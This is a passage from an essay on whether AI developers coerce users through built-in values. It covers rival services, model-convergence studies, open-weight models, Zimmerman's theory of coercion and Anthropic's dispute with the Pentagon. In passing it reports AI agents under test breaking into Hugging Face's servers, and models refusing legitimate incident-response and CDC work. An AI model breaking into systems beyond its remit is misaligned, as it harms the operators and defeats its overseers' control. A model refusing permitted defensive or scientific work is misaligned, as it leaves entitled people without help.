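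If a user's usual assistant refuses a request, she can often take that one request to a rival in a few minutes and keep using her usual assistant for everything else. This makes exit easiest when the assistant visibly refuses. Exit helps much less against an unstated leaning, because she doesn't know which of her questions to take elsewhere.

### What eight rivals are worth

Suppose a user dissents from her assistant's values on some matter and there are eight rivals. Each has a probability of 0.1 of suiting her, independently of the others. The probability that none of them does is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 0.43, so the chance that at least one suits her is

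1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 0.57, or 57 per cent.

Now suppose that all eight share the same values. Trying the other seven after the first leaves her chance at 10 per cent. If the eight fall into three groups, with the same values inside each group and independent values between them, her chance is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27 per cent. Her chance depends on the number of different sets of values available, which may be much smaller than the number of brands.

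| Chance that any one set of values suits her | All eight rivals share one set | Three different sets | Eight different sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | over 99% |

The figure of 0.1 is invented, and the right one depends on how unusual her views are. Someone with very rare views gains little from competition, even if every developer chooses its values independently. Someone with common views will probably find a suitable service, but she may not have needed to leave. The exit argument is strongest for people in between, and its strength for them depends heavily on how similar the rival services are.

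### How alike models are in their moral judgements

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that ten AI models, five American (including xAI's Grok 4) and five Chinese, favored nearly the same values. The researchers turned 3,000 Reddit dilemmas about work, money, education, relationships and ethics into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had four answers, each expressing a different value from a standard list of ten, such as security, tradition or achievement. The researchers counted how often each model chose each value, then correlated the counts for every pair of models. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of counts rise and fall together exactly across the ten values, and −1 means that they are opposites. Every pair of models scored between 0.99 and 1.00, while the correlations between pairs of people in a group of 47 American participants ranged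 from −0.79 to 0.98.

This contrast exaggerates how much more alike the models are than people. Each person answered about 107 scenario questions, while most of the models answered all 15,000 in five different wordings. Chance can considerably shift a profile based on 107 answers, and people who saw the same question twice in one sitting gave the same answer only 69.4 per cent of the time, so some of the variety among people is noise. Two models with the same profile can also disagree on particular dilemmas. For example, their totals would still match if one chose security when the question was about money and the other chose it when the question was about children.

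The profile that the models share is also close to the average American's. Huang, Qin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the average human answers and the average answers of the models. By this measure, then, the models have not converged on an unusual outlook. But the exit argument is supposed to protect people who differ from the average. A participant whose priorities were the opposite of the typical participant's would have found that all ten models shared the typical priorities instead of hers.

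*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* gives a similar picture with a different method. It used 29,134 choices between pairs of options to score each model on five "moral foundations", the broad concerns that psychologists use to describe moral thinking: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Sanctity scored lowest in all ten models. Authority scored highest in eight and loyalty in the other two. But the gaps were small. On average, authority led sanctity by 47 points on a scale like the one used to rank chess players, where that lead means winning roughly 57 per cent of direct contests.

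Agreement between models is less suspicious when people agree too. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that pairs of frontier models gave the same moral label 91.2 per cent of the time on average and closely matched the majority of human annotators, though the models selected different reasons for their labels than people did. If nearly everyone thinks that breaking a promise for fun is wrong, the models' agreement on this imposes nothing on anyone, and only a very unusual user would want a rival that disagreed.

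Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, asked five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba for yes-or-no verdicts on 100 scenarios, including runaway trolleys, pandemic triage and the editing of human embryos. All five models gave the same verdict on 79 of them. On the other 21, most of which moral philosophers also dispute, the models' agreement was close to chance.

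A user who rejected the shared verdict on any of the 79 would have found no support from the other four models. On each of the 21, at least one model gave each answer, which is roughly what a defender of exit would hope for. But the evidence is thin. Madur, an independent researcher working alone, wrote the scenarios himself, and no panel of ethicists checked them. The disagreement also shrank when he switched on each model's "thinking mode", in which it works through a problem before answering. The average number of model pairs that agreed on a disputed scenario rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Part of that rise may be a statistical artefact, since he had picked those 21 scenarios because the models disagreed about them the first time.

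Larger differences appear when a test forces models to choose between two good things. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will cut costs by 50 per cent, with no caveats. In another, a user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI replied, and Claude 4 Opus scored each reply from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, about 73 per cent of the total, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

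The differences also partly followed company lines. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility and Gemini models emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. A user tired of one assistant's emphasis on ethics may therefore find another noticeably more businesslike. The pattern was more mixed on social equity and justice, which are closer to what political critics complain about.

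Zhang and colleagues designed their scenarios to provoke disagreement, so the 73 per cent figure does not show how often models differ in ordinary use. Ten of their twelve models came from two companies, and some of the disagreement was between versions from the same company, which gives users a reason to change models but not necessarily companies.

These results can be reconciled because Huang, Qin and colleagues compared overall priorities, averaged across thousands of everyday problems, while Zhang and colleagues compared individual replies to awkward requests. Models could have the same average priorities and still handle a particular request very differently. A user therefore has a good chance of finding a rival that will do a task their current model refuses, but has much less choice when looking for an adviser with a different outlook on life, such as one that puts tradition before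 independence.

### Politics, and rivals that sell different values

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues, mostly international ones, using three wordings of each question and taking the majority answer. In its results table, all nine models took the same side on 11 issues, although its introduction gives the number as eight. The shared answers included that women should have equal rights, that Ukraine is justified in its war with Russia, that the Palestinian side is justified in its conflict with Israel, and that American foreign policy is imperialist. Someone who disagreed with the first of these would get little sympathy, but many reasonable people disagree about the last two, and none of the nine models took the other side.

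The main exception was DeepSeek's model, the only one to answer that China respects the rights of minorities, is not violating human rights in Xinjiang and has justified claims in the South China Sea. So a user can find only one rival with different values on these subjects, and its answers support the Chinese government. Four of the nine models came from OpenAI, so the test compared fewer companies than models. The researchers also posed many questions as a choice between two sides, which may have produced opinions that the models would not give unprompted in an ordinary conversation.

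In domestic politics, nearly every service may lean the same way. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reviews earlier studies and reports that political questionnaires consistently place language models on the left. It also describes a study in which people judged the models' answers. They preferred the more neutral answers and perceived a leftward slant across a range of models on American politics. If these findings are right, a conservative who leaves one assistant because of its slant will often find a similar slant in the next.

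A user who leaves to escape a model's values may also have to accept lower quality. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with the positions of German political parties and found that the leftward bias grew with the number of a model's parameters, the values it learns in training. Similarly, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used moral dilemmas and found that most models gave more weight than American adults do to the concerns that liberals emphasise, and less to those that conservatives emphasise. This gap widened as each major company's models became more capable. The author warns that the samples of questions and answers were small. But if the pattern holds, the first and third conditions for exit will be hard to meet together, because the rivals that differ most from the leading models will tend to be weaker.

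That study also found systematic differences between companies, so they aren't interchangeable despite the shared lean. The lean is also compatible with the finding that authority, usually counted among the conservative concerns, scored highest in eight models out of ten. A model can score higher on authority than on its other concerns and still score lower on it than the average American.

xAI is the obvious test of whether competition produces different values, because it offered Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative. The exit argument predicts that companies will build products for unhappy customers, as xAI did, but the measurements give it less support. Grok 4's profile in *Knowing But Not Doing* correlated at 0.99 or more with that of every other model, including Claude and the Chinese models. Like most of its rivals, it put authority highest and sanctity lowest. In the political test,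 Grok-3-mini gave all 11 of the answers that the other models shared. It differed from most of them on two general questions, though only one of those answers sounds conservative, that religion should have a role in public life. The other was that children should make the main decisions about themselves.

These tests may understate how different Grok is to use. Alali and colleagues and Huang, Qin and colleagues all reached it through xAI's interface for programmers, which would leave out any instructions the company adds in its own app. Few of the questions touched the American arguments over race and gender that critics usually mean when they call a model woke. Grok could well be more willing to make a crude joke or repeat an unpopular opinion while giving much the same advice about a marriage or a job. That difference would be enough for some users. But a new brand doesn't add a full set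 of independent values to the market. Grok may have raised the number in the earlier calculation from two to three, where a customer would have counted eight.

### Whether models also share their ideas

Some researchers see a sameness among models that goes beyond values. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A plot of the answers showed two main clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. Across 100 open-ended requests, different models' answers had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, on a measure of closeness in meaning where identical texts score 1.

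*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that such numbers mean little without a suitable comparison. Two answers to the same request will be fairly similar even if they contain different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still had a similarity score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after the correction. In a new test of 15 more recent models, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared time to a river, 13.6 per cent compared it to a weaver, and others used many rarer images. The paper concludes that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, and it leaves open whether there is one.

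They also found that rewording a request reliably produced more varied answers, and a user can do that without leaving her assistant. Neither paper is direct evidence about values, since two models could both describe time as a river and still give opposite answers about abortion.

### Knowing which rival is different

A user who disagrees with a model's default values also has to find a rival that suits her. She can check a company's published rulebook to see whether it forbids the thing she wants, but the rulebook is a less reliable guide to how the model will use its discretion. Zhang and colleagues gave three leading models the full text of OpenAI's rulebook and asked whether particular replies from OpenAI's models complied with it. Any two of the three agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, and they often disagreed because they had interpreted the same principle differently. An ordinary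 reader comparing two such rulebooks would probably do no better.

Trying both services and comparing the answers seems more promising, but the comparison can mislead a user who reveals her politics. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, varying the terms in the question, the assumptions behind it and what the user revealed about herself. When a user stated her ideology, the answers shifted towards her position. Someone who tells two new assistants that she is a conservative may get agreeable answers from both and conclude that they differ from the one she left, even if all three would give the same answers to a user who hadn't stated her politics.

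The language she asks in can also mislead her. Alali and colleagues found that on disputes between countries, models tended to support the side whose language the question was in. A Greek and a Turk could ask the same assistant about the Aegean islands in their own languages, and each conclude that it favors their country.

This readiness to adapt partly helps the defender. If a user can get a more agreeable answer by saying what she believes, she has less need to switch to a rival. But an answer that reflects her own view doesn't help if she wants to know what an independent adviser with different values would think.

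### Christiano's exchange on choice and convergence

The dispute about whether competition will supply different values is older than most of this evidence. Paul Christiano works on AI alignment, which he defines as the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), he worried that people annoyed by timid, inoffensive chatbots would turn against alignment research. He argued that alignment techniques only let developers decide how a system behaves. Developers could make different choices about whether to allow sexual content or political opinions, customers would be free to use whichever AI they wanted, and legislators would decide what to restrict.

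A commenter replied that there would be no backlash if most customers could find an AI that suited them. The commenter thought a backlash was likely only if economies of scale left very few competitive AIs, all too cautious for many people's tastes. People would then be right, in the commenter's view, to fear a concentration of power in the hands of developers or governments.

Christiano disagreed about the backlash. He asked readers to imagine someone who finds most house interiors ugly. She may end up in a house she likes and still be unhappy, because she spent much of her search avoiding ugly houses and because she has to visit other people's. People also get angry about products they never use. He accepted that the backlash would be bigger if all AIs did something than if only some did.

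The example shows that complaints about built-in values can be reasonable even when users can switch to a rival. The woman with unusual taste has something of a grievance, since she pays more than other people to get what she wants, but nobody has coerced her into living in an ugly house. A user who finds a suitable assistant on the ninth try is in much the same position.

Christiano expected only a few very large training runs, but he also expected developers to compete on price and earn ordinary profits. The commenter objected that developers might compete on price and still collude in other ways, for instance by training one shared ideology into all their models, and that governments might tolerate or even welcome this. The developers would then have little unusual economic power but enormous cultural power. The commenter added that if thousands of small developers each built their own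 designs, a customer would be much more likely to find an AI that shared or supported her outlook.

Christiano replied that such collusion would also be illegal if it reflected the companies' own preferences rather than their customers', and that it would make the companies an obvious political target. If it happened anyway, he thought it would most likely be a move by the dominant faction in a wider political or cultural conflict. In his view, people who stood to lose from that conflict should push back against AI development itself rather than hope that nobody could control AI.

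The legal answer covers only convergence by agreement. American and Chinese companies have little reason to conspire over how a chatbot weighs achievement against tradition, but the ten models in *Knowing But Not Doing* had almost identical profiles. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may be alike because developers draw on shared data sources or train on text that other models produced. Competition for the same customers could have a similar effect, since a company that wants as many users as possible has a reason to aim for the average person. A regulator would find no cartel in any of these cases, but the dissenter would be no better off than if there were one. Having thousands of developers to choose from wouldn't help her much either if they all trained on the same text.

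He concedes more in his second answer than he seems to. If a dominant faction brings the companies into line, the rivals will all change their values in the same direction at about the same time. People outside the faction would then have the fewest different services to switch to just when they had the most reason to leave. In his third answer, he suggests that they campaign politically. That may be good advice, but people who need to campaign have already lost the easy way out described in the exit argument.

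## Open-weight models as an alternative

Users who find the commercial services too similar can also use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download, run and modify. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, whose platform hosts many such models. Hugging Face first tried to use a leading commercial model to respond to the attack, but the model's safety rules blocked the work. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu.

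### What a download gives the user

Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini becomes subject to Google's decisions instead of OpenAI's. Google can change Gemini's rules next month, just as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from people who had come to rely on it. A person who downloads an open-weight model can keep that version for as long as they have a machine to run it on, and it will answer as it did before even if the developer changes its rules or goes bankrupt.

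She can also change the model's values by training it further on the kinds of answers she prefers. This can have a more lasting effect on leanings that written instructions would shift only briefly, and it can change rules that a chatbot's users cannot. People have published modified versions of open models that refuse fewer requests. Most users will never train a model themselves, but they can use models that others have modified, so someone with unusual views may need only one person who shares them and knows how to do it.

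The charge of coercion fails for anyone who runs an open-weight model, because they can change the values the developer set, contrary to the charge's first premise. Switching between commercial services doesn't give users that ability. But an open-weight model helps a dissatisfied ChatGPT user only if it is good enough for her purposes and she has some way of running it.

### How far behind open models are

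The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scored 151.6. This is between the scores of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released the previous November and December, though the margins of error overlap.

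Several later measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in September on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and six to seven months in October on cyber skills. These tests are much narrower than the index, so they don't show that the overall gap has widened since May.

The four-month figure may still be too low. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's figure, the lag would be nearly eight months. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because researchers often ran the open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may have degraded the models' performance.

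Whether a lag of four or eight months makes open-weight models an unreasonable alternative depends on the work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic its money. Someone who wants advice about a quarrel loses very little by using a model several months behind the best, but a software firm might lose contracts if its competitors all use the newest one.

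Some users want one particular model, even if others score higher. The people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o could not download it because OpenAI never released its weights.

### What it takes to run one

The French company Mistral released the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on October 29, 2026. Mistral gives its size as one trillion parameters. For a model of about that size, say 1.05 trillion, with each parameter stored in 4 bits, the weights alone take up

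1.05 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 525 × 10⁹ bytes, or 525 GB.

Four bits per parameter is already a compressed format, and at 16 bits the weights would take up 2,100 GB. A very good graphics card for a home computer has about 32 GB of memory, so the compressed weights alone would need 17 of them. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* says that the model isn't meant for home computers and that every example in the model's documentation uses eight graphics processors.

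The model's design saves a lot of computation but not much memory. The model contains 128 specialised subnetworks, called experts, and uses only four of them, plus one shared expert, at each step, so only about 52 billion parameters are active at a time. The next step may need different experts, so the machine has to have them ready in memory.

By the same calculation, a smaller model with 31 billion parameters, such as Google's Gemma 4 31B, needs about 15.5 GB and would fit on that one graphics card. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A home user may therefore be up to a year behind the frontier, although that finding is now more than a year old.

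She can also pay a company to run a large open model for her, and the price is unlikely to stop her. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens that a user sends to Mistral Large 4 and $2.10 per million that it produces. Suppose she sends 50 messages a day, each with 3,000 tokens of earlier conversation, and gets 500 tokens back each time. She would send 150,000 tokens and receive 25,000, which would cost about 16 cents a day, or less than $5 a month.

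However, a paid host could withdraw the version she likes or add its own instructions. Because other hosts can offer the same weights, she could then switch hosts and keep using the model. Businesses already use Chinese models through outside hosts. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs the few it uses only through approved American providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

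This protection depends on the licence. Mistral lets people retrain Mistral Large 4 and use it commercially, but a company needs a separate licence to offer it to others as a service. A firm that runs the model on its own servers for its own use doesn't need that licence, but a customer who can't afford eight graphics processors to run it depends on Mistral to license another host.

### The values that come with the weights

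Open-weight models acquire values in training, as closed ones do. Mistral says that Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, which it presents as the highest rate measured for an open model. Liscio and colleagues found that even downloadable models favour some values before anyone tries to steer them. A user who switches to a downloaded model without modifying it only exchanges one developer's values for another's.

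The other developer is often Chinese. China currently dominates the open-weight category, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and Chinese open models rank ahead of Mistral Large 4 on one widely used index, according to Mistral's own documentation. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public there to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. The rules don't apply to a copy run on a server in the United States, but a developer that trains one model for use in China and abroad has little reason to leave those values out of the version it gives away.

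In the tests described earlier, only DeepSeek's model defended the Chinese government's position on Xinjiang, but Chinese and American models had nearly the same everyday priorities. Someone who switched to a Chinese model to avoid her assistant's outlook on work or family would probably get a different account of Xinjiang but much the same advice on work and family.

Those results don't show how much of DeepSeek's position comes from the rules and how much from the Chinese text in its training data. A company can also add filters to its own service that don't come with the weights, so a downloaded copy may behave differently from the chatbot. Retraining could remove some of what remains in the weights, but only if someone notices it first.

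The supply of new models isn't guaranteed either. In 2026, China proposed export controls that would cover core technologies for models trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations, models with at least two trillion parameters, and models in the world's top ten on certain leaderboards. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the controls would not cover access through websites and programming interfaces. If the final rules follow the draft, foreigners might still be able to use the best Chinese models online but not download them. Copies they already had would keep working but slowly fall behind newer models.

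### Zimmerman's coercive offers

None of these shortcomings means that the developer of a closed model is coercing its users. If the only good model has values that a user dislikes, she may be unlucky, or the developer may be taking advantage of her. The case that she is being coerced is stronger if the developer helped cause her lack of better options, and Zimmerman gives an account of how an offer can become coercive in this way.

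He starts by conceding that the slave owner in Nozick's example makes a genuine offer. What makes it coercive is that there is another situation, not being a slave, in which the slave would much rather have been when the offer came. By itself this is far too broad, because nearly everyone who receives an offer would rather have started from somewhere better. Zimmerman therefore adds two conditions:

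1. The better situation was feasible when the proposer made the offer.
2. The proposer actively prevents the recipient from being in it.

Two cases illustrate the second condition. In the first, the owner of an island factory kidnaps a man, leaves him on the beach and offers him a terrible job the next day. In the second, the owner of the island's only other factory, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, reaches the man first and makes an equally bad offer. Both owners exploit the man's situation, but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper has kept him from the better jobs on the mainland.

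Zimmerman says much the same about monopolies, though more tentatively. A trader who quietly buys up the world's penicillin and charges an infected man an outrageous price coerces him. A trader who charges the same price after an accident has destroyed everyone else's stock only exploits him.

The man on the beach might find this distinction unhelpful, since he faces the same choice whichever owner speaks to him first. Zimmerman accepts that the man would be just as unfree if a storm had washed him ashore. But to accuse someone of coercion is to say that they made him unfree, so it matters who did it. Critics therefore need the distinction if they accuse a developer of coercing users, though not if they care only about how few options users have.

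### A developer that wants limits on open release

Suppose a developer sells access to a very capable model with a fixed rule that some users hate, and keeps the weights secret. Those users would strongly prefer a downloadable version without the rule. The developer refuses to publish one, but it doesn't prevent anyone else from offering a model without the rule. At worst, the developer resembles the second factory owner.

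Suppose the developer successfully lobbies for a law against releasing the weights of any comparable model. Zimmerman counts employers' lobbying for laws that weaken unions as a way of preventing workers from getting better terms, and the developer's lobbying looks very similar. The model and its price have not changed, but the developer's offer is now coercive to users who would otherwise have had the open version.

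A commenter in an online discussion makes a similar argument about Anthropic. The commenter doesn't mind if a company's model is more willing to help with some projects than others, as long as people can choose among many suppliers, including open ones. The commenter objects to a company that seeks to ban freely available models above a certain level, becomes one of the few permitted suppliers, and puts its own ethics into machines that people have to use to compete. Another participant replies that no company should have such a position, whatever it thinks about open models. That seems right, but, as with the kidnapper, a company that campaigned for its position bears more responsibility than one that merely ended up in it.

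On Zimmerman's account, a real developer would be in the wrong only if three conditions were met. First, the limits would have to exist. In November 2026, Reuters reported that American officials were considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had not restricted the Chinese developers. Second, the developer would have to have caused the limits, because a company that supports a law the government would have passed anyway hasn't prevented anything. Third, users would have to want the open alternative strongly, and most people who use a chatbot to plan dinners probably don't.

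The developer's motive may matter too. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who charge a man with trafficking heroin and later offer him a plea bargain. The first brings the charge because he thinks he can prove it, and thinks of the bargain only afterwards. The second has a weak case and brings the charge to frighten the man into a deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second makes a coercive offer, though he admits he doesn't know whether intention always matters. A developer that seeks limits on open-weight models because it fears a pandemic is more like the first prosecutor, and one that wants to keep its customers from leaving is more like the second. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which motive a developer has, since the same law serves both purposes.

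### What Anthropic has asked for

Critics' accusation that Anthropic wanted open-weight models banned to protect its business became prominent in July 2026, when Anthropic was the only leading developer to decline to sign an open letter defending open models. After the strong debut of Kimi K3, some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, 77 organisations signed the letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed it, although both sell closed models.

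In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), replied that his company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also agreed with the letter that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and give customers more control. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models*, he instead wants tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one), and mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

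The commenter therefore attributes a stronger position to Anthropic than the one Amodei states. But each of Amodei's measures could reduce the number of good open models. Chip controls would slow the Chinese companies that make most of the leading ones, and Amodei says he wants to slow China's progress for national security reasons.

Measures against distillation are harder to judge, because a developer that stops rivals from training on its model's answers may only be refusing to help them. Zimmerman discusses a similar case, in which workers in Youngstown, Ohio, tried to buy their steel plant and nobody would lend them the money. He leaves open whether the lenders prevented an alternative or merely failed to support one.

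Of the three, mandatory testing is the closest to what the commenter fears. The tests would be the same for open and closed models, but a closed model that failed could pass later with better safeguards. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, so its developer might have to show that the model is safe without them. If a failed test blocked release, the most capable open models might never come out. For users who wanted the strongest models on their own terms, the effect could be much the same as that of a ban on open weights.

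### The safety case and the reply

The main argument for limiting open-weight releases is that nobody can take back a released model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that openly releasing models with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It also sees a benefit in open models lagging behind the best closed ones, because defenders with access to the closed models get some time to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. AISI put that lag at four to seven months for cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

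There is already evidence of the danger. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received them, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Amodei worries even more about biology, where he thinks a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while defences would take years to build.

Defenders of open models answer that victims of attacks need them too, as Hugging Face did in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*,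 finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

The Hugging Face case is only one incident, and closed developers could handle similar ones by giving verified defenders fewer restrictions. The companies would still decide who counts as a defender. The argument for limits looks much stronger for biological weapons, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic and people can't be protected with a software update.

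If the danger is great enough, limits on open release may be justified even if they make a developer's offer coercive, since Zimmerman claims only that coercion is wrong unless something outweighs it. But while fear of a pandemic justifies keeping a model from helping to make viruses, it doesn't justify that model's opinions about breeders or taxes. Users would also find those opinions harder to escape if the only models of that quality were closed. The commenter therefore suggests that a company calling for such limits should also propose concrete ways to avoid imprinting its values on everyone else. It could, for example, keep its rules on weapons fixed and let users change the rest.

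## When an employer, school or government chooses the model

Rival services and open-weight models are alternatives only for people who choose their own model. An employee, a pupil or someone claiming a benefit may have to use the one an institution has picked. For them, the charge's third premise, that the user has no reasonable alternative, is much easier to defend. It is less clear who, if anyone, is coercing them.

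### Work, school and the public office

In August 2025, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on a podcast that he had told his engineers to sign up for AI coding tools by the end of the week. He called those who hadn't signed up to a meeting on Saturday and fired some who had no good excuse.

An employer's order to use a particular model can meet all six of Nozick's conditions for coercion. It probably fails Wertheimer's test, though, because an employer can normally decide which tools its staff use, just as it can tell them to do their duties or be fired. But suppose a company made its staff take questions about pay to an assistant it had instructed to argue against unions, and threatened to dismiss anyone who sought advice elsewhere. It would be using their jobs to control where they get advice about pay, which isn't its business. The employer would be making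 the threat, though the developer would deserve some blame if it knew.

Also in 2025, the public schools of Miami-Dade County, Florida, began giving more than 100,000 high-school students access to Google's Gemini. A student who dislikes Gemini's answer to a question about abortion can ignore it, unless a teacher grades work done with Gemini. The school would then be backing its choice of model with a penalty. Schools already grade work done with textbooks, which also contain values, and few people think that a textbook's publisher coerces the students. But a school board can read a whole textbook before buying it, whereas nobody can read every answer that Gemini will give, and Google may change the model halfway through the year.

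In January 2026, Anthropic announced that the British government had chosen it to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for job seekers. Such an assistant coerces nobody as long as people can still get help from an official. But suppose a man needed unemployment benefit to live on and could claim it only through the assistant, which wouldn't submit his form until he deleted his last job, at a gun shop. The government would then be coercing him, just as the town coerces the voucher claimant by making her give up her steak.

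Most theories would not count the developer as a coercer. It wrote the rule about guns, but it doesn't owe him the benefit and may never have meant the rule to affect a claim. That could change if officials reported the problem and the developer insisted on keeping the rule to put pressure on people who sell guns. The developer and the government would then both be responsible, since the government could still let him apply in person.

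### The terms Anthropic refused

The Pentagon has far more power as a customer than a benefit claimant does, but in 2026 it too complained that a developer was imposing on it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed, mostly uncontested history of the dispute.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control.

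In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not been written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

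Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

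Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He made the designation formal on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said he thought they were "very close".

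### Whether the disputed values were in the model

On March 12, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's "policy preferences" were built into its model. This differs from a complaint about contract terms, because striking a term from the contract does not remove a value that the developer has trained into the model.

Anthropic replied in court that its two limits existed only in the contract. It said it had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude. Once a model is deployed, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence against this account.

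Michael was still right that Anthropic trains values into its models. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, a private company's idea of a dangerous question hindered government scientists. That is a reasonable complaint about a built-in value, but Anthropic wasn't defending those refusals when it defended two contract terms that Claude Gov could not enforce.

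### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two laws to designate it. The first, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

The California court, which considered the first law, temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. It found that the government had punished Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no grounds for believing that it would sabotage anything. Arguing openly about a contract is not how a saboteur behaves. The court also found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with real fear of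 the company. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security a few days before calling it a risk, and officials later discussed working with it on its new model, Mythos.

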